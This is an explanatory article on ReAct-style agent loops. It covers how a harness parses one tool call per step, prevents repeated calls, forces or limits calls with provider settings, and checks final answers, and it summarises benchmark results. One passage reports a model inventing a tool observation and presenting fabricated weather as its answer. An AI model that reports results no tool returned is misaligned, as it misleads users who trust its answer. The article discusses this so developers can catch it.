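# ReAct-style agent loops with one tool call per step: how they act, avoid repeated calls and give a final answer

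## What is a reasoning-and-acting loop?

A reasoning-and-acting loop is a way of running a language model so that it can look things up or change things before it answers. The model writes a few words of reasoning and specifies one action. A program outside the model carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer or the program stops it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) named the pattern by combining "reason" and "act". *How do multi-step agents work?*, Hugging Face's guide to its smolagents software library, describes ReAct as "currently the main approach to building agents".

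### The parts of the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls and no loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) bases its definitions on that limit. The model can write a request to use a tool, which is a function such as a web search, a calculator or a file editor, but something else has to run the function. The request is called a tool call and contains the tool's name and arguments. The text that comes back is an observation, and any reasoning the model writes before the call is a thought.

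The harness is the program that runs the tool call, builds the model's input and determines whether the loop continues. An agent is the model and harness running together in this loop. A step is one pass through the loop, from the model's reply to the observation that follows.

Writers use "harness" for a whole product such as the coding agent Claude Code, for the program that scores models on test tasks, or for the layer that runs the loop. For the last sense, de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The program released with ReAct would probably fail the third condition, because it adds every step to the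 input and removes nothing. The definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) fits ReAct better. There, a harness is the system around the model that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when the run may stop.

De Macedo's requirement of an independent control distinguishes rules in the prompt, which the model may ignore, from rules in the harness, which run as code on every step and which the model cannot ignore. This distinction matters for preventing both repeated calls and unsupported answers. De Macedo ranks polite instruction as the weakest control, but the article is conceptual and reports no measurements, so the ranking is a hypothesis until experiments test it.

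Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the harness has to resend the transcript at every step. The transcript is the record of earlier thoughts, calls and observations. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes each pass through the loop as one call to the model. The input contains the system prompt, the user's message and all earlier calls and results, so it grows with every step. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that this growth is limited by the context window, the largest amount of text a model can handle in one call, including both input and output.

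Long runs need a way to shorten the transcript. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, checks after each tool result whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold, and compacts it if so. Anthropic's Agent SDK, which lets developers run the loop behind Claude Code in their own programs, similarly replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. A model may therefore break a rule in the prompt because the rule is no longer in the transcript. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts again on every request.

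### The ReAct formulation

Yao and colleagues start from the standard description of an agent in reinforcement learning. At time $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ from a set of possible actions $A$. It chooses according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns a probability to each action given the context $c_t$. The context is everything so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

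For a language model, the context is the transcript, and the policy is how likely the model is to continue that text in each possible way.

Choosing the right action may take several inferences from the context. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that only acts makes three searches to answer a question but fails to produce the correct final answer, because that requires reasoning over the question and all three results together. In another, an agent in a simulated household keeps trying to use a pepper shaker at a sink, even though its observations have already shown that there is no pepper shaker there.

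ReAct's remedy is to enlarge the set of actions:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

Here $L$ is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. An action from $L$ is a thought. It doesn't affect the environment, so it returns no observation. It is only added to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and helps only when the model reads it later. The paper lists several uses for thoughts: splitting a goal into parts, bringing in common knowledge, picking out the relevant part of an observation, tracking progress, and changing a plan that has failed.

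Since $L$ is unbounded, an agent could hardly learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, a model that already had a strong command of language. They left its weights unchanged and showed it a few human-written examples. They used six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In the question-answering examples, a thought precedes every action. In household and shopping tasks, which can take dozens of actions, thoughts appear only occasionally, at points determined by the model's output.

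The code that Yao (2023) released in *ReAct Prompting* differs slightly from the formal account. In the household task, the harness replies "OK." to each thought, and each thought counts as one of the actions allowed in the run. In the question-answering task, a thought doesn't use an extra step because it shares one with the action after it.

In a more recent formulation, from *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an action is either a tool with its arguments or $\text{Finish}(y)$, which ends the run with answer $y$. Thoughts no longer count as actions, and any notes the model keeps go into a separate memory. The objective is the task reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times a penalty for the run, which may measure the number of calls, delay, fees or risk. The model can therefore stop at any step, and a call that adds nothing lowers the objective.

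### Three actions on Wikipedia

For question answering, the original ReAct agent had three actions.

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name. If no such page exists, it returns up to five similar titles.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string, like the find function in a web browser.
- `finish[answer]` submits the answer and ends the task.

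Yao and colleagues deliberately made these tools weaker than the search engines of the time, which could retrieve far more than a lookup by exact page name. They wanted to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to force the model to find the right page by reasoning.

`lookup` is described as returning the "next" match, so two identical calls can return different and useful text. This matters for any rule about repetition. The released code keeps a counter for the current search string. Calling `lookup` again with the same string returns the second matching sentence, then the third, and after the last one the message "No more results." `search` has no counter, and repeating it normally returns the same five sentences. It also resets the `lookup` counter, so the agent loses its place on the page.

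### The loop in pseudocode

The whole loop fits in fourteen lines. The letters mark the points at which a harness can impose a rule.

```
transcript = instructions + tool_descriptions + question
for step in 1 .. step_limit:
    reply = model(transcript)
    thought, call = parse(reply)                      # A: after parsing
    if call.tool == "finish":
        problem = check_answer(call, transcript)      # D: on the final answer
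        if problem is none: return call.answer
        observation = problem
    else:
        problem = check_call(call, transcript)        # B: before execution
        if problem is none: observation = run(call)
        else: observation = problem
        observation = add_notes(observation)          # C: after the observation
    transcript = transcript + thought + call + observation
```

At point A, the harness can reject a reply that does not contain exactly one usable call. At B, before running the call, it can compare the call with earlier ones and refuse it. At C, after the call has run, it can attach a warning or detect that the result is identical to an earlier one. At D, it can withhold an answer. A refusal at B or D replaces the observation, so the model receives the reason at the next step and can try something else. If the loop runs out of steps, the run ends without an answer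 from the model.

Developers can add their own code at most of these points in current software. Anthropic's SDK lets them attach functions, called hooks, that run before a tool executes, after it returns and when the agent finishes. If a hook rejects a call, the tool does not run and the model receives the rejection message. Hugging Face's *Agents*, the reference manual for smolagents, lists functions that run at every step and a separate set of final-answer checks. Each check receives the proposed answer and the agent's memory of the run, and returns true or false.

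In smolagents, a step is one thought followed by one tool call, whereas Anthropic's loop accepts several calls in a single reply. Anthropic's loop also needs no final-answer tool, because it ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is asked, "Who designed the railway station in the town where the composer Ilse Marend was born?" The composer, town and architects are invented, but the tools behave as they do in the released ReAct code. The question has two hops because the agent must find the town before it can look for the architect.

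| Step | Transcript the model reads | Thought | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, question | I need Marend's birthplace, then the designer of its station. | `search[Ilse Marend]` | Ilse Marend was a composer and organist. She was born in Halvorsted. … |
| 2 | The same, plus step 1 | She was born in Halvorsted. I need that page. | `search[Halvorsted]` | Five sentences on the town's river, market and population. |
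| 3 | The same, plus steps 1 and 2 | Nothing here about a station. I can look for "railway" on the page. | `lookup[railway]` | (Result 1 / 2) The railway museum is the work of Jonas Tveld. |
| 4 | The same, plus steps 1 to 3 | Tveld designed the museum. There is one more match. | `lookup[railway]` | (Result 2 / 2) Oda Brekhus designed the railway station. |
| 5 | The same, plus steps 1 to 4 | The designer was Oda Brekhus. | `finish[Oda Brekhus]` | None. The run ends. |

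The agent had to finish the first search before starting the second, because the name Halvorsted first appears in the transcript in the first observation. By step 5 the transcript holds the question and four complete steps, and the model can copy the answer from the last observation. This is a supported answer, meaning that every claim in it traces back to something a tool returned.

Step 4 repeats the call from step 3, with the same tool and argument, and finds the answer. A harness that refused every identical call at point B would have stopped the run just before that. If the agent had called `lookup[railway]` twice more, it would have received "No more results." both times. The second of those calls would have been an unproductive repeat, one that returns the same observation and adds no information. A rule at point B can check only the call itself. To distinguish a useful repeat from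 an unproductive one, the harness needs either the observation, which is available at point C, or knowledge of how the tool behaves.

A similar error can occur at the end of the run. If the model had called `finish[Jonas Tveld]` after step 3, a check at point D that only searched the transcript for the name would have found it and accepted the answer, even though the observation containing the name is about the museum.

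### Where the pattern came from

The reasoning half of ReAct comes from chain-of-thought prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples in the prompt, each with the intermediate steps written out before the answer. In one, a man with five tennis balls buys two cans of three, and the solution shows 5 + 6 = 11 before the final answer. With eight such examples, PaLM-540B set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, did not benefit.

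Two of their control experiments suggest why a thought comes before an action. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, too late to affect it, or wrote only a row of dots in place of the steps, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. These were arithmetic problems without tools, so the results make ReAct's ordering plausible but don't prove that it works there. Yao and colleagues raised a different objection to chain-of-thought, which is that the model reasons only from what it learned in training, so it cannot check a fact, and an early error carries through to the end.

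The acting half of the loop has a close precursor in OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. At each step the model had to issue one command from a fixed table: search, follow a link, find text, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or end. Any other text used up an action but had no other effect. The model wrote no reasoning between commands. Each step began with a fresh input instead of a full transcript, and a short written summary was the only memory of earlier steps. ReAct restored the full record and added thoughts. Yao and colleagues name a robotics system, Inner Monologue, as their closest predecessor because it fed text about the results of actions back to the model. They argue that its "monologue" was limited to the state of the surroundings and what remained to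 be done.

After browsing ended, WebGPT's harness let the model write an answer only if it had quoted at least one passage as a reference. The rule was crude, since a single irrelevant quotation satisfied it. ReAct has no such check. In Yao's released code, `finish` accepts any string, including one that no observation mentions.

The code doesn't check for repeated calls either, and Yao and colleagues saw the effect in their results. In a frequent error specific to ReAct, the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop.

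Each gap suggests a rule. An agent should not repeat a call unless the call can return something new, and it should submit only an answer that its observations support. A designer can write either rule into the instructions, which are on the first line of the pseudocode, or build it into the harness, at B and C for repeated calls and at D for answers. The instructions in the released ReAct prompt describe the three actions and the format of a step but contain neither rule.

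## How does the harness get exactly one action from each reply?

At point A of the loop, the harness has to turn the model's reply into a tool name and arguments. Developers use labelled free text, a JSON object, or the model provider's built-in function-calling feature. These formats differ in how much work the harness has to do and which mistakes the model can still make.

### Free text and the stop sequence

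ReAct's original format is ordinary text with labels. In the worked example about the composer Ilse Marend, the first reply would look like this:

```
Thought: I need Marend's birthplace first.
Action: search[Ilse Marend]
```

The harness finds the "Action:" label and splits the text after it into a tool name and an argument. This works with any model that can follow a format.

But a language model continues text, and the prompt has shown it that an observation follows each action. If nothing interrupts the reply, the model may write the observation too:

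```
Thought: I need Marend's birthplace first.
Action: search[Ilse Marend]
Observation: Ilse Marend was born in Norrhavn.     (no tool has run)
Thought: Now I need the page on Norrhavn.
Action: search[Norrhavn]
```

*Dummy Agent Library*, a tutorial that follows Hugging Face's course on agents, shows the model Kimi-K2.5 responding to a question about the weather in London. The model wrote a correct call to a weather tool. No tool had run, but the model then added an observation of partly cloudy skies and 12°C and gave that as its final answer.

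The tutorial fixes this with a stop sequence, a string that ends the reply as soon as the model produces it. With "Observation:" as the stop sequence, the reply ended after the call. The harness ran the tool, appended the real result to the partial reply and called the model again. This time the model answered that it was sunny with low temperatures, as the tool had returned. The tutorial shows only one case, so it demonstrates that the error can occur but not how often.

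An invented observation can cause errors in later steps if the harness adds the whole reply to the transcript. It looks exactly like a real result there, and the model treats it as one from then on. A later check that searches the transcript for evidence would find it too.

The stop sequence also usually limits a text reply to one action, because it ends the reply before the model can start the next step. But a model can write two "Action:" lines in a row, or label its invented result "Result:", and neither contains the stop string, so the harness still has to count the actions it finds.

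### A JSON object with a fixed schema

KodeAgent, a Python library for agents, asks the model for a JSON object, a standard text format made of named fields. The same action becomes:

```
{"thought": "I need Marend's birthplace first.",
 "action": "search",
 "args": "{\"entity\": \"Ilse Marend\"}"}
```

To end the run, the model sets `action` to `FINISH` and puts the answer in the `final_answer` field. Another field, `task_successful`, lets it report that it could not complete the task.

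A schema specifies which fields an object must have and what type of value each one takes. The harness can check a finished reply against the schema, or the provider can enforce the schema as the model writes, excluding any next piece of text that would break it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes this kind of constraint for custom tools, whose input a developer can restrict with a formal grammar.

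Enforcing a grammar can cause problems. OpenAI's service may reject a grammar that is too complex. A grammar can also push the model away from the kinds of text it learned to write. OpenAI warns that the output may then be very long or repetitive, or have valid syntax but the wrong meaning. It suggests fixes such as a tighter grammar, examples in the prompt and more reasoning effort.

KodeAgent's schema defines an object with only one `action` field, which leaves no natural place for a second call. But the arguments are a string inside that object, and a schema that only requires a string accepts any text there. This is probably why KodeAgent's prompt warns at length about empty arguments, wrong parameter names and unescaped quotation marks. The library also has a function that parses the reply as plain text when structured output fails.

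### Native function calling

With native function calling, the developer sends the provider a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The provider returns any call as a separate item in the reply. In OpenAI's current interface, the example would look roughly like this:

```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_7", "name": "search",
 "arguments": "{\"entity\": \"Ilse Marend\"}"}
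```

The harness runs the tool and sends back an item of type `function_call_output` with the same `call_id`. Because the harness supplies this item itself, it needs no stop sequence to separate real observations from the model's own text. With OpenAI's reasoning models, the harness must also return any reasoning items that came with the call.

OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training, so the definitions count towards the context window and the bill.

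A setting called strict mode makes the arguments follow the schema reliably. Without it, they may not match. In strict mode, the developer must mark every field as required and forbid extra fields, though a field can allow an empty value. If the developer leaves the setting out, OpenAI's newer interface converts the schema to strict form where possible and otherwise uses non-strict mode. Its older Chat Completions interface is non-strict by default. Strict mode doesn't check whether the values are correct, so a search for the wrong composer is still a valid call.

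### Measurements of plain text against native calls

Strehlow, Küster and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a single-model loop in *SAGE*. In one, they listed the tools in the prompt and instructed the model to write one call at a time as JSON in its ordinary text. The other used native function calling. The tests covered 102 simulated actions in areas such as warehouse management and a smart office, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

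| Measure | JSON in ordinary text | Native function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Score, tasks needing one call | 4.52 | 4.68 |
| Score, tasks needing several calls | 3.81 | 4.20 |
| Time in seconds, one call / several | 2.36 / 6.14 | 5.24 / 8.45 |
| Total tokens, millions | 3.478 | 3.120 |

Native calling scored higher on both sets of tasks, but the native version could also request several calls in one reply. That may explain part of its larger lead on tasks that needed several calls. The gap of 0.16 on tasks that needed one call is probably the better estimate of the format's effect, because that ability matters less there. The plain-text version used about 11% more tokens (units of text), which Strehlow and colleagues attribute to its limit of one call per reply.

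The plain-text version was faster. Strehlow and colleagues attribute this to its single model module and ordinary text output. But the native version also uses a single module, so only the output format could explain the difference between them.

Format errors did the most damage when the harness mistook them for final answers. The plain-text version treated any reply without a valid call as final, so malformed JSON, or extra text around the JSON, could end the run early and send the user the broken call. This version did especially badly with Mistral-Small-24B, a smaller open model, and Strehlow and colleagues think the custom format was the most likely reason. They also found that quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, noticeably reduced the accuracy of tool calls while preserving most other abilities. Their main proprietary model, GPT-4o mini, dates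 from July 2024, and current models probably make fewer of these errors.

### Replies without exactly one usable call

A harness can respond to an irregular reply in four main ways.

| Response | What the harness does | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Runs nothing and returns the reason as the observation | Uses up a step |
| Retry | Discards the reply and calls the model again with the same input | The same input may produce the same mistake |
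| Run the first call | Runs one call and refuses or removes the others | The first call may not be the most useful one |
| Run all | Runs every call in the reply | The model wrote the later calls before seeing the earlier results |

When a reply contained no action, the *SAGE* harness accepted it as the answer. Many loops built on native tool calling end the same way. Such a harness can't reliably distinguish a call omitted by mistake from a finished answer. A final-answer tool solves this because every valid reply must then contain a call. The harness can reject a reply without one and ask the model to call either an ordinary tool or `finish`.

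Rejecting a call with malformed arguments works well because the error usually explains how to fix the call. In an example in KodeAgent's prompt, the model calls a search tool with no arguments. The observation reports that `query` is missing, and the next call includes it. A plain retry wouldn't give the model that information. OpenAI's Agents SDK for JavaScript, documented in *Tools*, reports an error in strict mode if the arguments don't fit the schema. With strict mode off, the tool has to check its own input, and OpenAI's sample tool returns a short request to try again. *SAGE* also tries to repair the call before running it, by converting a value of the wrong type where the conversion is simple.

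**An unknown tool.** OpenAI's sample code raises an error when the model requests a function that doesn't exist. If the harness doesn't catch the error, one wrong name may stop the whole program. A harness can instead return the error as an observation, with a list of the valid names. The stock-price tool in *Dummy Agent Library* handles a wrong argument the same way, returning the symbols it recognises when it receives an unknown one. A schema that lists the permitted tool names can prevent the error if the provider enforces it.

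OpenAI advises developers to assume that a reply may hold several calls. Running only the first keeps the limit of one per step and still makes progress. However, according to *OpenAI Functions Calling*, a set of personal notes on the interface, the next request fails if any call in the reply has no matching result. The harness therefore has to remove the extra calls from the transcript or answer each one with a message saying that the call did not run. The message is more informative because it shows the model that the call must still be made if its result is needed.

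When the model requests too many calls at once, Agno, another agent framework, runs only as many as its limit allows. But the limit covers the whole run, so setting it to one would allow a single call in total, not one per step.

When a reply contains more than one call, rejecting the whole reply is safer than running only the first call if the calls change something, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, and the first makes sense only together with the second. Running all the calls abandons the limit of one per step.

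A reply may contain **a tool call together with a final answer**. The model wrote that answer before seeing the call's result, so the answer can't be based on it. KodeAgent forbids the combination and repeats the rule in four places in its prompt. OpenAI's SDK handles the case in the harness instead. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a loop in which the SDK runs any tool calls and continues, returning a result only when the model has produced a final answer and no tool work remains.

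The harness should check for a tool call before it checks for a final answer. The London weather reply contained a call, an invented observation and a final answer, so a harness that looked for "Final Answer:" first would have returned the invented weather without running the tool. With native calling, a reply may contain both `search` and `finish`. The harness should check for other calls before it accepts `finish`, even if `finish` comes first in the list.

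### Settings that limit or force calls

Providers let developers rule out some of these replies in advance. OpenAI has two relevant settings. `tool_choice` controls whether the model must call a tool, and `parallel_tool_calls` controls whether it may make several calls in one reply. OpenAI defines them separately, and together they give these possibilities:

| `tool_choice` | Parallel calls on | Parallel calls off |
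|---|---|---|
| `auto` (the default) | Zero, one or several calls | Zero or one call |
| `required` | One or more calls | Exactly one call, to any tool |
| A named function | Exactly one call to that function | The same |
| `none` | No calls | No calls |

Turning off parallel calls is not enough to get one action from every reply, because the model can still answer with text alone. For a loop with a final-answer tool, the best fit is to also set tool choice to `required`. The model must then call a tool at every step, and it finishes by calling the final-answer tool.

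Turning off parallel calls limits the model to at most one call per reply, even if the prompt asks for more. In an example from LangChain, a developer turns them off, asks GPT-4.1 mini to call a tool twice, and gets one call back. The reply still contains a list, as Brian noted when announcing the setting on OpenAI's developer forum, but it never has more than one element.

If a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one reply, OpenAI turns off strict mode for those calls, so their arguments may be malformed. OpenAI also recommends disabling parallel calls for one version of GPT-4.1 nano, which sometimes calls the same tool several times in a reply.

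Control over tool calls varies by provider. AG2, an agent framework, lists a parameter that forces or prevents tool calls for most of the providers it supports, including Anthropic, Google and Mistral. It lists none for Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer. Without such a parameter, the harness has to rely on its own checks at point A.

With OpenAI's options, a developer can force one named tool, but can't require that tool while leaving the model free to call others in the same reply. A response in the forum thread *Feature request* recommends requiring the model to call some tool, checking whether the reply includes the needed one, and forcing it in a second request if not. An instruction in the prompt may help, but it doesn't guarantee the call.

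### When a forced call prevents the run from ending

Forcing a tool call is safe for a single request but can prevent a loop from ending. Suppose the harness ends the run when the model replies without a tool call, but `tool_choice` stays on `required`. After each result, the model must call a tool again, even if it already has everything it needs, so it can never send the reply that would end the run.

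Developers have run into this problem. The forum post *Infinite loop with "tool_choice": "required" or type* describes a program that worked normally with `tool_choice` set to `auto`. With `required`, or with one function forced by name, the model kept returning the same calls under new IDs. *Tool_choice = auto sending content and tool_calls* reports an endless loop after `required` was turned on in the Spring AI framework, which waits for a reply without a call before it returns anything. The harness caused both loops, so telling the model not to repeat itself could not have ended either one.

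By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK resets `tool_choice` to `auto` after a tool call, according to its documentation. A developer can therefore force the agent to look something up before it answers, and the model can still reply in text afterwards. Setting `reset_tool_choice` to false disables the reset.

The SDK can also end the run after a tool call. With `stop_on_first_tool`, it returns the first tool's output as the final response without calling the model again. With `StopAtTools`, it does this only for tools the developer names, so the developer can build a final-answer tool.

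By default, `tool_choice` resets to `auto` after the first call, so the model can reply with text and skip the final-answer tool. To require one call at every step, a developer can name `finish` in `StopAtTools`, set `tool_choice` to `required`, turn off parallel calls and disable the reset. The model can then end the run by calling `finish`, which also meets the requirement. Forcing `search` by name would keep the loop from finishing, because the model could never call `finish`. Even with `required`, the model may keep calling other tools, so the harness still needs a step limit.

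## Does writing out reasoning between actions improve results?

A harness can run the loop without thoughts, because its parsing and checks work just as well on replies that contain only a call. Thoughts add tokens to the transcript, so they are worth writing only if they lead to better actions or answers. Yao and colleagues found in 2022 that they did. Later tests with other prompted models gave mixed results, and developers have since trained models to reason between calls without a prompt like ReAct's.

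### The 2022 experiments

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with simpler methods by deleting parts of the same worked examples. Deleting the thoughts left an agent that only acts, deleting the actions and observations left chain-of-thought, and deleting all three left plain questions and answers. They ran each version with PaLM-540B on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a set of claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. On HotpotQA, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

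| Method | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question and answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back on the chain-of-thought majority | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Chain-of-thought majority, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

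Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored below the plain prompt, which used neither reasoning nor tools. It beat the plain prompt on FEVER, where a true and a false claim may differ by a small detail that the model has to look up. Systems trained specifically for these tasks scored far higher than every prompting method, with 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

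The best results came from combining the model's own knowledge with Wikipedia. One method switched to chain-of-thought sampling when ReAct ran out of steps. The other sampled chain-of-thought answers first and switched to ReAct if the most common answer appeared in less than half of them, a sign that the model was unsure. Both methods needed only three to five samples to match the score that chain-of-thought alone reached with 21.

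Thoughts helped much more in tasks with long sequences of actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent finds and moves objects in a simulated household, and a game can take more than 50 actions. Yao and colleagues tested 134 games with six prompts, made by choosing and ordering two of three worked examples for each type of task. The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games and the worst solved 48%, while the best acting-only prompt solved 45%. Without thoughts, the agent failed to split goals into smaller ones or lost track of what it had already done.

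The content of the thoughts seemed to matter too. In another version, the model could use its thoughts only to break down the current goal and state the current subgoal. It couldn't use them to determine when a subgoal was complete or to apply common sense about where an object might be. With its best prompt, this version solved 53% of the tasks.

On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tasks, compared with 30.1% for acting without written reasoning. Human experts had a success rate of 59.6%.

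These comparisons all used PaLM-540B. Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct on GPT-3, which solved 78.4% of the ALFWorld games, but they reported no acting-only result for it. Depending on the choice of examples, ReAct's ALFWorld score ranged from 48% to 71%, a spread almost as wide as the gap between the scores of the best ReAct and acting-only prompts.

Smaller models could not learn the pattern from a prompt. With the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models (trained them further) on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in correct answers, and ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion model.

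### How ReAct and chain-of-thought failed

To see why ReAct scored lower than chain-of-thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read and labelled 200 runs by hand, 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect answers from each method.

| Label | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Among correct answers** | | |
| Correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
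| **Among incorrect answers** | | |
| Reasoning error, including failure to escape repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer that did not match the reference wording | 29% | 28% |

With access to Wikipedia, no failures in this sample came from invented facts, but reasoning errors became about three times as common. Both methods failed on roughly 70% of questions, so the percentages are comparable. They imply that reasoning errors caused about a third of all ReAct runs and about a ninth of chain-of-thought runs to fail.

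Yao and colleagues blame the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which they think gives the model less freedom in how it reasons. When a search returned nothing useful, the model's reasoning also went wrong, and it had trouble recovering. The table doesn't count runs stuck in repetition separately, so it doesn't show how common they were.

The 0% figure applies only to incorrect answers. Among correct answers, 6% relied on invented reasoning or facts, and a harness that checked only for correctness would have missed these.

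### The objection that the examples did the work

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that ReAct's success on ALFWorld came from the similarity between the examples and the task. Yao and colleagues had always shown the model two solved games of the same type as the one it had to play, so a model that had to heat something saw two examples of heating something. The model might therefore have been copying the pattern in the examples, with the thoughts contributing little.

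Verma and colleagues tested this by changing one feature of the examples at a time. They moved all the thoughts to the start of the example, replaced them with an empty encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step, or swapped object names for synonyms, such as "oven" for "microwave". They also used examples from other types of household task, which share up to 80% of their actions with the type being tested.

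*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a later version of the study, added the acting-only comparison. The table gives its ALFWorld success rates in percent.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No thoughts (acting alone) | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
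| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Empty encouragement | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The bottom row strongly supports the claim about similarity. No model solved more than 7% of the games when both examples came from another type of task. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate also fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two.

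However, the similarity between the examples and the task can't explain why ReAct beat acting alone in 2022, because both prompts used the same example games. GPT-3.5 Turbo also fell from 46.6% to 10.4% with all the thoughts at the start when both examples came from another task type, so the weakness isn't specific to interleaved thoughts. Dependence on similar examples seems to be a general problem with prompting these models by example.

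The acting-only row is more direct evidence against ReAct, because GPT-4 solved 70.0% of the games without written thoughts and only 26.7% with them. The other three differences are small enough to be chance. Bhambri and colleagues used 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and only 60 for GPT-4 and Claude, and with 60 games the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about ±13 points.

The harness may account for part of GPT-4's loss. Verma and colleagues used the released ReAct code to interact with the game, and that code counts thoughts as actions, so a model that writes many thoughts has fewer actions left. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because of its output format. It wrote justifications before its actions, and Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a parser that could handle them.

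Moving the thoughts to the start improved results for all the OpenAI models in the table. The model still writes a plan before it acts, so this is evidence only against interleaving thoughts with actions. Planning at the start works in ALFWorld because one general plan fits the whole game: find the object, take it, and put it where it belongs. Bhambri and colleagues note that moving the thoughts is possible only because the household doesn't change on its own. It would not work as well for the question about Ilse Marend, where the second search depends on the first.

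There is little evidence outside ALFWorld. Bhambri and colleagues repeated the test on WebShop, but no model got above 8% with any prompt, which is too low to show whether thoughts help. They did not test HotpotQA or FEVER. *SkillGen* (2025) compared the two formats on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, and allowed 20 actions in each, not counting thoughts. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 43.4% of tasks with thoughts and 40.2% without. Using thoughts took twice as many model calls, because each thought needed its own call.

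The objection about examples hardly applies directly to harnesses that give the model tool descriptions but no solved tasks. A similar objection could apply if a model's training tasks closely resembled the tests. The finding that thoughts sometimes worsen results doesn't depend on examples in the same way, so it needs checking on newer models.

### Models that reason between calls because of their training

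Reasoning models learn in training to write intermediate text before they answer. In a ReAct agent, they do this at every step before the tool call, according to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). Developers often call this interleaved thinking. MacStories, a technology news site, credits Anthropic with pioneering it in Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to combine reasoning with tool use. The company already had examples of each without the other, so it wrote a prompt that told the model to make tool calls during its reasoning. The model did this unreliably, but often enough to provide a starting point for reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. DeepSeek then trained it on about 85,000 agent tasks, more than half of them search tasks. Yao and colleagues had found in 2022 that fine-tuning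 taught models to alternate reasoning with actions better than prompting did, and DeepSeek's training uses the same idea on a much larger scale.

DeepSeek-V3.2 can also run with its reasoning turned off, so other researchers have used it to measure what reasoning adds. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests agents that control smart homes, and *AgentWebBench* (2026) tests agents that gather information from websites. The table shows some of their smart-home success rates, in percent, and web-search scores for the top three results.

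| Task | Source | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a user's preferences, simple | *SMH-Bench* | 74.0 | 48.0 |
| Controlling one device, simple | *SMH-Bench* | 90.7 | 73.3 |
| Answering questions about the home, simple | *SMH-Bench* | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| Interpreting an ambiguous request, medium | *SMH-Bench* | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Web search, one agent with tools | *AgentWebBench* | 35.0 | 20.1 |
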